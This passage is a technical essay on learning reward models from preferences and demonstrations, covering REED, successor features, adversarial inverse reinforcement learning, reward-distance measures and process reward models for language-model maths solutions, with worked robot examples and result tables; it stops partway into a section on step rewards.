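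The first task has two versions. The distillation version trains the network to make its prediction match the encoding of the actual next state. The contrastive version trains it to tell the actual next state apart from a batch of other states.

The software first trains the reward model on the dynamics. It then picks pairs of clips on which three copies of the model disagree, collects labels for them, and fits the rewards with the usual Bradley–Terry formula.

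Metcalf and colleagues argue for REED on the grounds that people probably judge outcomes, not individual pairs of state and action. Suppose a robot can reach a parcel by driving forwards or by turning round and reversing, but the labelled clips only show it driving forwards. Nothing in particular pushes an ordinary network to give reversing the same reward. In REED, the features for both manoeuvres have to predict nearly the same next state, so they tend to be similar, and the linear layer gives both manoeuvres similar rewards even though only one was labelled.

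### What happened with 50 labels

The experiments used simulated robots and simulated labellers. The baseline method, PEBBLE, rewards the agent for exploring before the first labels arrive, and recalculates the rewards for past experience whenever the reward model changes. In the table, a score of 1 means the agent performed as well as one trained on the true reward. Scores are averaged over 10 runs with different random seeds and over all of training, so faster learning raises them.

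| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | With REED, distillation | With REED, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 50 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Two-legged walker | 500 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Four-legged walker | 50 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Four-legged walker | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Running cheetah | 50 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Running cheetah | 500 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Arm pressing a button | 2,500 | 0.37 | collapsed | 0.49 |
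| Arm pressing a button | 10,000 | 0.66 | collapsed | 0.65 |
| Arm sweeping an object into a hole | 2,500 | 0.15 | collapsed | 0.21 |
| Arm sweeping an object into a hole | 10,000 | 0.28 | collapsed | 0.47 |

The main table of the 2024 paper lists 0.31 for the contrastive version on the four-legged walker. This looks like a misprint for 0.83, the figure in the paper's abstract, its full results and the 2022 version.

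With 50 labels, both versions of REED clearly beat the baseline on all three locomotion tasks. Metcalf and colleagues also report that REED matches existing methods with a tenth of the labels. That holds for the four-legged walker, where REED with 50 labels beat PEBBLE with 500. It nearly holds for the two-legged walker (0.66 against 0.74) but not for the cheetah (0.70 against 0.86). When the reward model worked from camera images, REED with 50 labels beat PEBBLE with 500 on all three tasks, although every cheetah score in that comparison was below 0.1.

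They also say the benefits are especially pronounced when some labels are wrong. Their figures for the contrastive version with 50 labels don't support this for a labeller that reverses one answer in ten. On the four-legged walker, REED raised the score from 0.38 to 0.83 with a perfect labeller, but only from 0.40 to 0.49 with this one. The gain was also smaller with this labeller on the other two locomotion tasks.

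### The robot arm

The distillation version failed on the arm tasks because most of the numbers describing the scene barely change from one step to the next. The network could therefore do the dynamics task perfectly by giving every state the same encoding, which contains nothing useful. The contrastive version avoids this because it has to pick out the true next state, which is impossible if all the encodings are identical. The distillation version did work on camera images, which differed more from one another.

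The contrastive version's gains on the arm tasks may not come from the dynamics task at all. REED needs a network that encodes states and actions separately, so Metcalf and colleagues also tested that network without the dynamics task. On the locomotion tasks they tested, the network alone did about as well as PEBBLE or slightly worse, so REED's gains there do seem to come from the dynamics task. On button pressing with 2,500 labels, PEBBLE scored 0.37, the network alone 0.58 and full REED 0.49. On sweeping with as many labels, the scores were 0.15, 0.33 and 0.21. Results varied a lot between runs, so these scores don't show that the dynamics task hurts performance on the arm tasks, but they aren't evidence that it helps either.

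Metcalf and colleagues found that too much training on the dynamics made the reward model worse at predicting preferences on the sweeping task, so they trained on the dynamics only at every fifth update of the reward model.

*Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a similar pattern for a network that estimates values instead of rewards. Training the network to also predict its own future features had a less consistent effect across environments than any other component. The paper conjectures that this added task preserves useful information when rewards provide little, but may hurt when rewards are informative enough. This would fit REED's locomotion results, where its advantage is mostly larger with 50 labels than with 500.

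### Would any extra task have worked?

An extra task gives a network more training data, which might improve its features whatever the task. To check this, Metcalf and colleagues replaced next-state prediction with image augmentation. They trained the network to give the same encoding to a camera image and a copy with a different crop and slightly altered colours. This task uses all of the agent's experience but doesn't teach the network what actions do. The table gives average scores across five amounts of feedback, from 50 to 1,000 labels.

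| Task, from images | PEBBLE | With image augmentation | With REED, distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Four-legged walker | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Running cheetah | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Image augmentation achieved about a third of REED's gain on the two-legged walker, 60% on the four-legged walker and nearly all of it on the cheetah, so part of the benefit comes from having an extra task. Prediction seems to matter most when labels are scarce. With 50 labels on the two-legged walker, augmentation left the score at 0.06, while REED raised it to 0.18.

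The augmentation control is good evidence that predicting the next state helps, but it also differs from REED in training only the encoding of states, while REED trains the encoding of actions too. A stricter control would train on states and actions together but pair each state and action with a randomly chosen next state. The comparison also covers only locomotion from images, while the main results come from direct readings of the simulated body.

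### What the simulated labellers leave out

The standard simulated labeller adds up the true reward in each clip and prefers the clip with the higher total. The experiments therefore test whether REED can recover a known reward from a few comparisons, and on locomotion tasks it can. They can't test the claim that people judge outcomes, because no people took part. The 2022 paper listed a user study as a next step, but the 2024 paper again used simulated labellers.

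Real people also seem to judge clips by what could happen after they end. A simulated labeller that only adds up rewards never does this, so its labels contain no forecast for the reward model to learn. With human labels, features that make the next state easy to predict might also make it easier for the reward model to fit the forecast and output it as a reward, and these experiments don't rule that out.

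The published tests of reuse are also limited. Metcalf and colleagues froze some learned rewards and used them to train new agents from scratch. On the four-legged walker with more than 200 labels, the new agents learned faster than agents trained on the true reward. On the two-legged walker, the new agents usually did slightly worse than agents that had learned alongside the reward model, which Metcalf and colleagues take as a sign of over-fitting to the steps used in training. Each new agent had the same body and physics as the old one.

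These results therefore don't show whether a REED reward still works after the dynamics change. If a technician wired the robot's motors backwards, for example, REED's features would still predict the old result of "left", and the reward model might keep rewarding that action. An ordinary reward model that scores actions can make the same mistake. A useful experiment would compare the two after such a change, to see whether training a model to predict the old dynamics makes the mistake more common or harder to correct.

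Metcalf and colleagues also didn't test whether the learned reward favours states that the agent visits often. The dynamics task draws its examples from the agent's own experience, so common states have more influence on training and their features are likely to be more accurate. This could make the learned rewards of rare states unreliable, though it wouldn't necessarily make those of common states too high. The true reward is known in these simulations, so researchers could check by comparing the learned rewards of rare and common states whose true rewards are equal. The agents' good scores are only indirect evidence, because an agent may rarely enter the states where its reward model is wrong.

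### Putting the dynamics in the target

REED uses the dynamics to shape the features but fits the reward layer only to preferences. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024) uses the dynamics to set targets for the rewards themselves.

Their method trains a separate network to predict the next state from everything earlier in a clip. This network assigns attention weights, which measure how much it uses each earlier step. The software then takes the clip's total predicted reward and divides it among the steps in proportion to those weights:

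target for step t = (attention weight of step t) × (total predicted reward of the clip)

If a four-step clip has a total of 10 and weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, the targets are 1, 1, 6 and 2. The reward model trains on both these targets and the preference labels. The idea is that people probably based their choice on the few moments that best summarise the clip, and that those moments are also the most useful for predicting what comes next.

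On six robot-arm tasks, this raised the average score from PEBBLE's 0.56 to 0.66, and on three locomotion tasks from 0.48 to 0.59. Dividing the total equally among the steps did little better than PEBBLE, so the attention weights matter. Verma and Metcalf also tried putting dynamics only in the features, using a task that makes two states' features similar if their rewards and next states are similar, but this improved only marginally on PEBBLE. This is the closest to a direct comparison of putting dynamics in the features and putting them in the targets, and using the targets worked better. But they didn't run REED, whose next-state task is different, so the result doesn't show that REED's features are inferior.

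Verma and Metcalf also weighted the dynamics target so heavily that it outweighed the preferences, and the reward model then learned nothing useful. This happened because a reward of 0 at every step satisfies the target perfectly, as does any positive or negative multiple of the attention weights. The dynamics can help the model divide credit within a clip, but the model can learn whether the clip was good only from the labels.

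Dividing credit this way risks rewarding states that are important for prediction but that people want only as a means to something else. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the attention weights picked out the point where the character jumps towards a rope, which a player wants to reach only to get to the rope. If the reward model moved credit to that point, an agent might gain by returning to it or staying near it. The higher scores on the nine robot tasks suggest that this wasn't a serious problem in those tasks. Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that their method assumes the states important to people are also the ones important for the network's predictions.

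In *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024) train a reward model for text whose features are not cleanly separate from its target. They train the features at each point in a preferred answer to resemble those at later points in it, and to differ from those in rejected answers. Because the preference labels determine which futures count as good, the features come to encode what tends to lead to a preferred ending, which is closer to a value than to neutral knowledge of the dynamics. Nath and colleagues say they want the score to be entangled with an estimate of action values.

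This helped the model recognise correct solutions to maths problems. The chance that it scored a random correct solution above a random incorrect one rose by up to 9 percentage points. Mixing value into the score does little harm when an answer is finished, because there is little left to predict. The score for an unfinished answer is a prediction of success, so a developer who used it as a reward at every step would be using a value as a reward.

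### Saving labels without changing the reward model

A dynamics model can also reduce the need for human effort when it is separate from the reward model. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) trains one network to predict next states and another to predict rewards. A planner simulates many sequences of actions with the first network, scores them with the second and carries out the start of the best one. People can compare the simulated clips, so the robot doesn't have to perform dangerous or useless behaviour just to get a label. The same dynamics network can also serve several users who want different things. *UBP2* (2026) also learns separate models, and it chooses which behaviour to try partly by how uncertain their predictions of rewards, dynamics and values are.

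REED and these methods seem right to learn the dynamics from experience and what people want from labels. *RENEW* tried learning the dynamics from preferences instead, and found that it took a very large number of labels to match ordinary training on observed steps, even when the labeller made no mistakes.

More labels also can't fix every error that starts in the dynamics. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyse a case where the software has to infer the true state with a learned dynamics model because it can't observe it. For example, a robot may have to guess from its earlier movements whether a door is locked. The reward model then trains on these guesses. Under certain conditions, they bound the error in the learned reward by a sum that includes one term for having too few comparisons and another for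 mistakes in the dynamics model. More comparisons shrink the first term towards zero but don't change the second. Their proof doesn't cover REED, because REED keeps retraining its features, but a reward model that relies on wrong predictions could have a similar problem.

*Residual Reward Models* (2025) needs fewer labels because it starts from a reward an engineer already has and uses preferences to learn a correction. This puts the prior knowledge directly into the output, so if the starting reward is based on distance, the agent is rewarded according to distance until the labels correct the reward.

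Saving labels matters less now that AI systems can supply them cheaply. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, GPT-5.6 Luna ranked three to five images of a simulated robot arm per request, and the best configuration reached an average final success rate of 86%. But *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) warns that having more labels doesn't remove the assumptions built into them, and that generated labels can share the shortcuts of the model that produced them. GPT-5.6 Luna ranked the images by how far the task appeared to have advanced, so its labels may mix closeness to the goal with what people want.

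## Can wants be stored apart from the dynamics, so that they survive a change in the world?

Suppose workmen block the corridor and the robot needs 12 steps to reach the parcel instead of 8. The parcel is now worth 10 × 0.9¹² = 2.82, less than the dock's 3.24, so the robot should recharge. If it has stored only the old value of 4.30, it will still set off for the parcel. A robot that stored the owner's 10 and 4 separately from the distances could keep both numbers and correct the distance that changed.

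### Splitting a value in two

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, showed how an agent can learn to describe each state by the states that follow it. In this successor representation, M(s, s′) is the discounted number of visits to s′ that the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows its policy. The value of s is then

V(s) = sum over all states s′ of M(s, s′) × r(s′)

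M depends on the dynamics and the policy, while r depends only on what people want. For the robot fetching the parcel, M is the discount of 0.430 and r is 10. Multiplying them gives the original value of 4.30.

A table of all pairs of states becomes impossibly large in most environments. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore describe each step with a short list of features, φ, and keep a list of weights, w, that measures how much each feature matters. The reward is φ · w, which means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. The weights stay the same throughout, so they can come outside the sum:

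Q(s, a) = E[φ₀ · w + γφ₁ · w + γ²φ₂ · w + …] = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …] · w = ψ(s, a) · w

The list ψ contains the successor features. In the corridor, the two features can be "at the parcel" and "at the dock", with weights (10, 4).

| Plan | ψ before the block | Value | ψ after the block | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the parcel | (0.430, 0) | 4.30 | (0.282, 0) | 2.82 |
| Go to the dock | (0, 0.810) | 3.24 | (0, 0.810) | 3.24 |

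The weights are the same before and after. The separation also helps when the owner's wants change but the corridor doesn't. If the owner raises the weight for docking from 4 to 6, the robot can calculate that docking is now worth 4.86 and go to the dock without taking any practice steps.

Barreto and colleagues tested only changes in wants. In one experiment, an agent crossed four rooms and picked up objects whose rewards changed every 20,000 steps, for 250 tasks. It stored the successor features of its earlier policies. On each new task, it multiplied them by the task's reward weights and chose the action with the highest estimated value under any stored policy. If the estimates are exact, this is at least as good as following the best stored policy. The agent's average return was more than double that of an earlier method for reusing policies, which had roughly doubled the return of ordinary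 Q-learning.

They also proved a limit on how much the agent can lose on a new task before it learns more. The limit is 2/(1 − γ) times the largest size of the features times the distance between the new weights and the nearest old ones, plus a term for estimation errors. This limit can be very loose. With γ at 0.9, raising the docking weight from 4 to 6 gives a limit of 20 × 2 = 40, although no plan in the corridor is worth more than 10.

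### What the split leaves out

Successor features are specific to a policy. After the workmen block the corridor, the old policy for fetching the parcel leads the robot into the barrier, so that policy's successor features fall to (0, 0). The value 0.282 is for a new policy that takes the detour, and the robot has to learn that policy before it can use the value. A new want can also require a policy the robot hasn't learned. If the owner asks for a letter from a side room that neither stored policy visits, both policies have a successor feature of 0 for "at the letter", so no weight on that feature will send the robot there.

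The weights also can't express a want that the features don't describe. If the features cover only the parcel and the dock, the owner can't ask for quiet at night. Barreto and colleagues avoided this problem in a test with a robot arm by giving the agent its distance to each of 12 target positions as features. The agent trained on only 4 of the targets, but it could already represent the other 8 and improved on those as well. A follow-up, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019), gives guarantees for rewards that the features can only approximate, and uses the rewards of earlier tasks as features.

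The mathematics also allows reachability to get into the weights. Barreto and colleagues suggest that a weight could represent a feature's availability as well as its desirability. Suppose the parcel is on its shelf only three times out of four, and an engineer lowers its weight from 10 to 7.5. The robot then correctly values fetching it at 3.23. But the owner still wants the parcel as much as before, and if deliveries become reliable, the robot will undervalue it until somebody restores the weight to 10. The engineer should have put the availability into ψ, which would have become (0.323, 0).

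### Giving the reward after training

Recent work uses this split for zero-shot reinforcement learning. An agent first learns from recordings without rewards. Under the definition in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), it must then produce a good policy for any reward without further planning or learning. Researchers often call such an agent a behavioural foundation model.

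A leading version, the forward–backward representation (FB), learns many policies at once and gives each a code, z. One network, F(s, a, z), describes the future after an action under policy z, and another, B(s′), describes a state as a destination. Training adjusts them until F · B approximates how often the policy will visit s′. When someone supplies a reward function r, the software averages r(s)B(s) over the recorded states to get z, then picks the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that F is a set of successor features for a rescaled version of B. The code z therefore serves as the weights.

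*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the resulting policy is optimal if a weighted sum of the learned features can reproduce the reward exactly. But the features are usually learned from the dynamics. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) lists predicting the next state among the ways to learn them. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) found this method competitive with more complex ones, as long as an extra training term stopped all states from getting the same features. Such features could describe two neighbouring shelves almost identically, because the robot can move between them in one step. No weights could then express that the owner wants only the parcel on the upper shelf.

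These agents also handle changed dynamics badly. In *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) trained them on recordings from many mazes with different walls, and from a simulated ant walking in winds from different directions. FB averages the futures in its training data. If the door is on the left in some mazes and on the right in others, the averaged policy suits neither kind of maze. In the maze experiments, FB did no better than moving at random.

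Their remedy is to give the agent a short recording of random movement in the new environment. A network summarises the recording as a code for the dynamics, which is passed to F. Giving the code to B as well made the results worse, so B stays the same in every environment. In the table, higher scores are better.

| Method | Mazes seen in training | New mazes | Winds seen in training | New winds |
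|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB | 0.20 | 0.10 | 390 | 250 |
| FB given the number of the training environment | 0.92 | 0.08 | 780 | 50 |
| Belief-FB, which infers the dynamics | 0.76 | 0.45 | 680 | 550 |
| Rotation-FB, which also groups policy codes by environment | 0.88 | 0.55 | 740 | 640 |

An agent that only knows which training environment it is in has learned nothing it can use elsewhere. Inferring the dynamics helps a lot, though scores still fall in new environments. Rotation-FB, the most successful version, trains with codes that depend on the environment as well as the task, so the best results here didn't come from the cleanest separation of wants from dynamics. Bobrin and colleagues warn that random movement may not reveal enough about a more complex environment.

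### Why demonstrations don't settle the reward

In all these methods, somebody supplies the reward. Inverse reinforcement learning instead tries to infer it from recordings of an expert, so the inferred reward may describe the expert's environment rather than what the expert wants.

Recordings of an expert can't fully separate wants from dynamics, because potential-based shaping changes the reward without changing the best policy. For any reward that explains the expert's behaviour, every choice of potential gives another that explains it equally well. For example, a recording of a robot walking down a corridor to a parcel fits a reward of 10 on arrival and the optimal advantage equally well. If workmen then block the corridor, the stored advantages send the robot into the barrier.

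Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled, for a given set of dynamics, if it leads to the same best policy as the true reward under all of them. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains two competing programs. A policy tries to behave like the expert, and a classifier tries to tell the policy's steps from the expert's. The classifier estimates the probability that a step came from the expert as

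D = exp(u) / (exp(u) + π(a | s)), where u = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The policy receives a score of log D − log(1 − D), which rises as its steps look more like the expert's. When neither program can improve, u equals the optimal advantage. Because u is built from a reward, g, and a shaping term based on h, the advantage is split into those two parts. Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the optimal value plus a constant, if the same action in the same state always has the same result and the true reward depends only on the state. In the corridor, h would learn the 4.30 at the start and the 4.78 one step nearer the parcel. After the change, the engineer keeps g and discards h.

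### The state-only theorem

The underlying theorem assumes that the expert picks better actions more often, without always picking the best. How often the expert chooses each action then reveals how much better it is than the alternatives. The only thing left open is an amount f(s) that shifts all the action values in a state equally. If the true reward r and the learned reward r′ both depend only on the state, they must satisfy

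r′(s) − r(s) = γ × (average of f over the next states) − f(s)

The left side doesn't depend on the action, so the average of f must be the same for every action. If actions have deterministic results, f must have the same value at every state the agent can reach from s in one step.

Fu and colleagues call two states linked if the agent can reach both in one step from some third state, or if a chain of such links connects them. Their decomposability condition requires all states to be linked. When it holds, f is the same everywhere, and the learned reward is the true reward plus a constant. They also proved a converse, that a reward disentangled for all dynamics must depend only on the state.

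A simple corridor fails this condition. Suppose a robot patrols numbered squares and must move one square left or right at each step. From square 4 it can reach 3 or 5, and from square 5 it can reach 4 or 6, so chains only link odd squares with odd squares and even squares with even squares. If we add 1.9 to the reward on every odd square and subtract 1.9 on every even one, with γ at 0.9, the discounted changes from an even starting square sum to −1.9 + 0.9 × 1.9 − 0.81 × 1.9 + … = −1. The sum is the same whichever way the robot moves, so no recording of its patrols can reveal the changes.

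If an engineer later lets the robot stand still, it can stay on an odd square and collect 1.9 at every step, for a total of 19, and may never patrol again. Recordings of a robot that could already wait would have ruled this out, because from square 4 it could reach 3, 4 or 5. Fu and colleagues likewise suggest adding an option to stay put as one way to meet the condition.

Even when the condition holds, the learned reward may include an unknown constant. Fu and colleagues treat this constant as harmless, but in a task that can end, it can make a robot pace the corridor instead of fetching the parcel.

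### The maze and the ant

Fu and colleagues first tested their method on small random environments with 16 states, where only state 0 earned a reward. The version whose reward depended only on the state recovered the true reward. A version whose reward also depended on the action recovered a shaped advantage, and after the dynamics changed, an agent trained on it did only slightly better than one moving at random.

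In a larger test, a point had to reach a goal in a maze. During training it had to go left around a wall, and afterwards the wall moved so that the point had to go right. Only agents trained on the state-only AIRL reward reached the goal consistently. Rewards that depended on actions encouraged the agent to take the old route, which was now blocked.

The hardest test changed the body instead of the surroundings. The researchers inferred a reward from a simulated four-legged ant running forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The table gives the disabled ant's average scores over five runs.

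| What the researchers transferred | Score |
|---|---|
| The true reward | 315.5 |
| State-only AIRL reward | 130.3 |
| State-only reward from an earlier method, GAN-GCL | −43.4 |
| A policy that imitated the expert, with no reward | −58.8 |

With the AIRL reward, the ant learned to turn its body and crawl on its hind legs, which no demonstration had shown. This is good evidence that the reward captured the purpose of the behaviour and not just its form. Still, the ant scored only 41% of what it achieved with the true reward, so much of the true reward's benefit was lost.

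Later researchers had less success. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that its version of AIRL couldn't retrain a changed ant, and suggested that the particular leg changes in the original test may have made relearning easier. *oIRL* (2020) gave ants with altered bodies harder tasks, such as turning two corners in a maze or dealing with a large movable block. AIRL had few or no successful runs in the maze.

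### A weaker condition on the dynamics

Some critics blamed the decomposability condition for such failures, since many environments may not meet it. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a different condition. Let P be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the best policy, I the identity matrix and |S| the number of states. They require

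rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

This means that if f in every state equals its average over the next states, f must be constant. They state the result for γ approaching 1.

P is usually unknown for a real environment, so they treated it as a table drawn at random, with all tables equally likely. The probability that the condition holds then approaches 1 as the number of states grows. They found similar results when they assumed some prior knowledge, such as where obstacles are. However, most tables drawn this way let the agent jump between distant states, while a robot can only move to nearby places.

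The patrolling robot also casts doubt on whether the condition is sufficient. If its policy sometimes turns left and sometimes right, it can eventually get from any square to any other, and the rank condition holds. But its behaviour still doesn't reveal the additions on odd and even squares, which mislead it once it can wait. So the rank condition doesn't seem to rule out every hidden bonus that decomposability does.

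Zhang and colleagues conclude that the learning algorithm used inside AIRL causes the poor transfer. Algorithms that reuse old experience need less practice than those that learn only from what the current policy has just done, but they argue that reuse makes the inferred reward less accurate. They recommend inferring the reward with PPO, which doesn't reuse old experience, and then training in the new environment with SAC, which does. In one set of transfer tests in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), rewards inferred with PPO gave the best results, and rewards inferred with SAC did badly whichever algorithm then used them. The failed replication with the ant also used an algorithm that reuses experience, which may explain why it failed.

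### Wants about how something is done

A state-only reward can specify that the parcel should arrive but not that the robot should use little force on the way. Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that rewards for walking robots normally include a penalty for large motor movements. AIRL can't recover such a penalty if its reward ignores actions.

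When Fu and colleagues tested imitation without changing the environment, the state-only reward scored 891.9 on a running cheetah, compared with 1839.8 for the version that could use actions. On an ant, the scores were 1089.3 and 1238.6, and on a swimmer they were almost equal. Restricting a reward to states, which protects it against change, can therefore make it worse at describing the original task.

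Qureshi and colleagues let the reward depend on actions and use a shaping term whose potential is empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. They report that their rewards transferred well to a maze with a moved passage and to a crippled ant. The state-only theorem does not guarantee that such a reward will transfer, so the case for it rests on these experiments.

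It may help to ask whether the owner cares about an action or about something it causes. For example, an owner may penalise a robot for running its motors at full power because they don't want the parcel jolted. After a technician fits stronger motors, half power jolts the parcel as much as full power did before, but isn't penalised. If the state includes a shock sensor reading, a state-only reward can penalise the jolts themselves, whatever motors the robot has. But if the owner cares about power use because they pay for the electricity, the reward should include it.

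### Comparing rewards without running them

Researchers usually check a learned reward by training an agent on it and watching what the agent does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) explains why this can hide mistakes. Suppose the owner prefers the parcel to the dock and the dock to the bottom of the stairwell, but the learned reward ranks the stairwell second. The robot will correctly fetch the parcel when it can, but if the parcel is out of reach, it will head for the bottom of the stairwell instead of the dock.

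Comparing the two rewards number by number doesn't work either, because shaping can make equivalent rewards look very different. Gleave and colleagues' measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), first converts each reward to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently at random. Adding the three averages removes shaping. For example, if a reward consists only of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and m is the average potential, the averages are γ²m − γΦ(s′), −γm + Φ(s) and −γ²m + γm. Their sum cancels the original reward, leaving 0.

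EPIC then measures the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards and reports √((1 − ρ)/2). The result is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and 1 for exact opposites.

A small EPIC distance limits how much an agent can lose by following the wrong reward, even under untested dynamics. When γ is 0.9, the limit is 160K times the distance times the size of the true reward, where K is larger when the sampled steps cover the agents' behavior less well. In the corridor, with 11 squares and 2 actions, uniform sampling guarantees only that K is at most 242, so the limit may be useful only when the distance is tiny.

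### Why a comparison may need the dynamics

EPIC's random pairs include steps that can't happen, such as a robot jumping across a room. Including them makes sense if the world might change in any way, but a learned reward was never trained on such steps, so its output there is arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore draw next states from a model of the environment. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) uses almost the same formula as EPIC, and shaping still cancels, but it evaluates rewards only on steps that are possible or nearly so.

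They compared the two measures on a simulated arm that had to reach a target. The table gives each reward's distance from the true one and the return of an agent trained on it.

| Reward | EPIC distance | DARD distance | Agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Correct for possible steps, random for impossible ones | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Learned from numerical labels | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
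| Learned from preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

EPIC rates the reward learned from preferences as closer to the true reward than the one learned from numerical labels, although the preference-based reward led to far worse behaviour. DARD ranks the two correctly, but the gap between 0.050 and 0.064 barely indicates how bad the behaviour will be.

DARD's advantage depends on the dynamics staying roughly the same. If a new door allows a step that the model had ruled out, DARD's comparison won't have covered the reward for going through it. Wulfe and colleagues also advise against DARD when all nearby steps earn nearly the same reward, as with a smooth reward for closeness to a goal, because noise in the learned reward can then outweigh the real differences.

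The dynamics are also useful for finding out how much an error in the reward matters. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a world that moves to a random state whatever the agent does. All policies do equally well there, so even a completely wrong reward does no harm. A measure that ignores the dynamics can't detect this.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances between rewards for a particular environment. It builds on Skalse and Abate's (2023) proof that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by shaping, positive scaling, or moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward.

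Moving reward between outcomes is harmless only while the dynamics stay the same. Suppose a robot can take a lift that works half the time. A reward of 2 when the lift works and 0 when it jams has the same average as a reward of 1 either way, so both rewards rank every policy identically. Once an engineer repairs the lift so that it always works, taking it earns 2 under the first reward and 1 under the second, and the robot may choose differently.

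One STARC distance standardises a reward by converting it to

average over next states of [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] − V(s)

where V is the value under some fixed policy, such as moving at random. This is the advantage of action a under that policy. The advantage's dependence on the dynamics is useful here, since it removes every difference that can't affect the ranking of policies in this environment. After rescaling, the distance is 0 exactly when the rankings agree. Skalse and colleagues proved that a small distance guarantees a small loss and that a large one means that some choice of policies would lead to a large loss.

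They tested the measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments. The correlation with the loss from following the wrong reward was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for this version of STARC. Estimates from samples can be far off. For a simulated arm, they estimated the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy as 0.90 instead of 0, although the measure still ranked the copy as closer than three rewards that were actually different. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) reports that STARC takes much more computation than EPIC or DARD because it has to compute the values.

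Skalse and colleagues suggest using the dynamics of the environment where the agent will work, if it differs from the training environment. An engineer who expects the corridor to be blocked could measure the distance between the learned and true rewards twice, once with the corridor open and once with it closed. A learned reward that has absorbed travel distances from the open corridor could match the true reward when the corridor is open but differ from it when the corridor is closed.

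All three measures need a true reward to compare against, and one rarely exists outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest learning several rewards by different methods and trusting the largest group that agrees. But if all the methods learn from people who look ahead when they compare clips, the rewards could agree because they share a forecast.

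## Do step rewards for language models pay for easy steps?

Mathematics problems are among the few training tasks with a true reward, because software can check the final answer. But a language model may write dozens of steps before that answer, and a single score at the end doesn't show which steps helped. Many developers therefore train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution.

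In this setting, the state is the problem plus the steps written so far, and the action is the next step. The dynamics are trivial because writing a step always adds it to the state, so nothing can jam as the lift did. Whether the right answer is reachable depends only on the skill of whoever continues the solution.

### Whose chance of success?

Having people mark each step right or wrong is slow and expensive. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the human labelers with a second language model, the completer. They defined a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer. They measured this by having the completer continue the solution from that step eight times and using software to check each answer. The step's soft label is the fraction of answers that are correct, and its hard label is 1 if at least one is correct and 0 otherwise.

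The soft label estimates a value, with the completer as the policy and a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The hard label is more generous. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the label is 1 with probability

1 − (1 − q)⁸

This is the value for a completer that gets eight tries and needs only one success. The hard label is 1 in 99.6% of cases when q is 0.5, and still in 57% of cases when q is 0.1.

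Either label can change when a developer switches to a stronger completer, even though the step stays the same. *GenPRM* (2025) points out that on hard problems the completer may fail even from a correct step. *SCAN* (2025) treats the resulting labels as noise caused by the completer's limits. A low score for a correct step is an error if the score is supposed to measure correctness, but it is an accurate forecast of what that completer can finish. Sampling adds error in both cases, as *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) explains. With eight attempts and a true chance of success of 0.5, the soft label is typically off by about 0.18.

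The term "process reward model" covers both models that estimate the chance of eventual success and models that judge whether a step is correct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) distinguishes the two, and the difference matters when a developer turns the scores into rewards.

### Ten safe steps

Imagine two solutions to a problem that the completer solves half of the time. The first opens with a step that raises the chance of success to 0.9, then adds nine steps that don't change it, so its final answer is right nine times out of ten. The second takes three harder steps, which raise the chance to 0.6, 0.7 and 1.0, so it is sure to reach the answer.

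| How the scores become a reward | Ten safe steps | Three useful steps | Effect of ten more safe steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | 9.0 | 2.3 | +9.0 |
| Take the lowest score | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |
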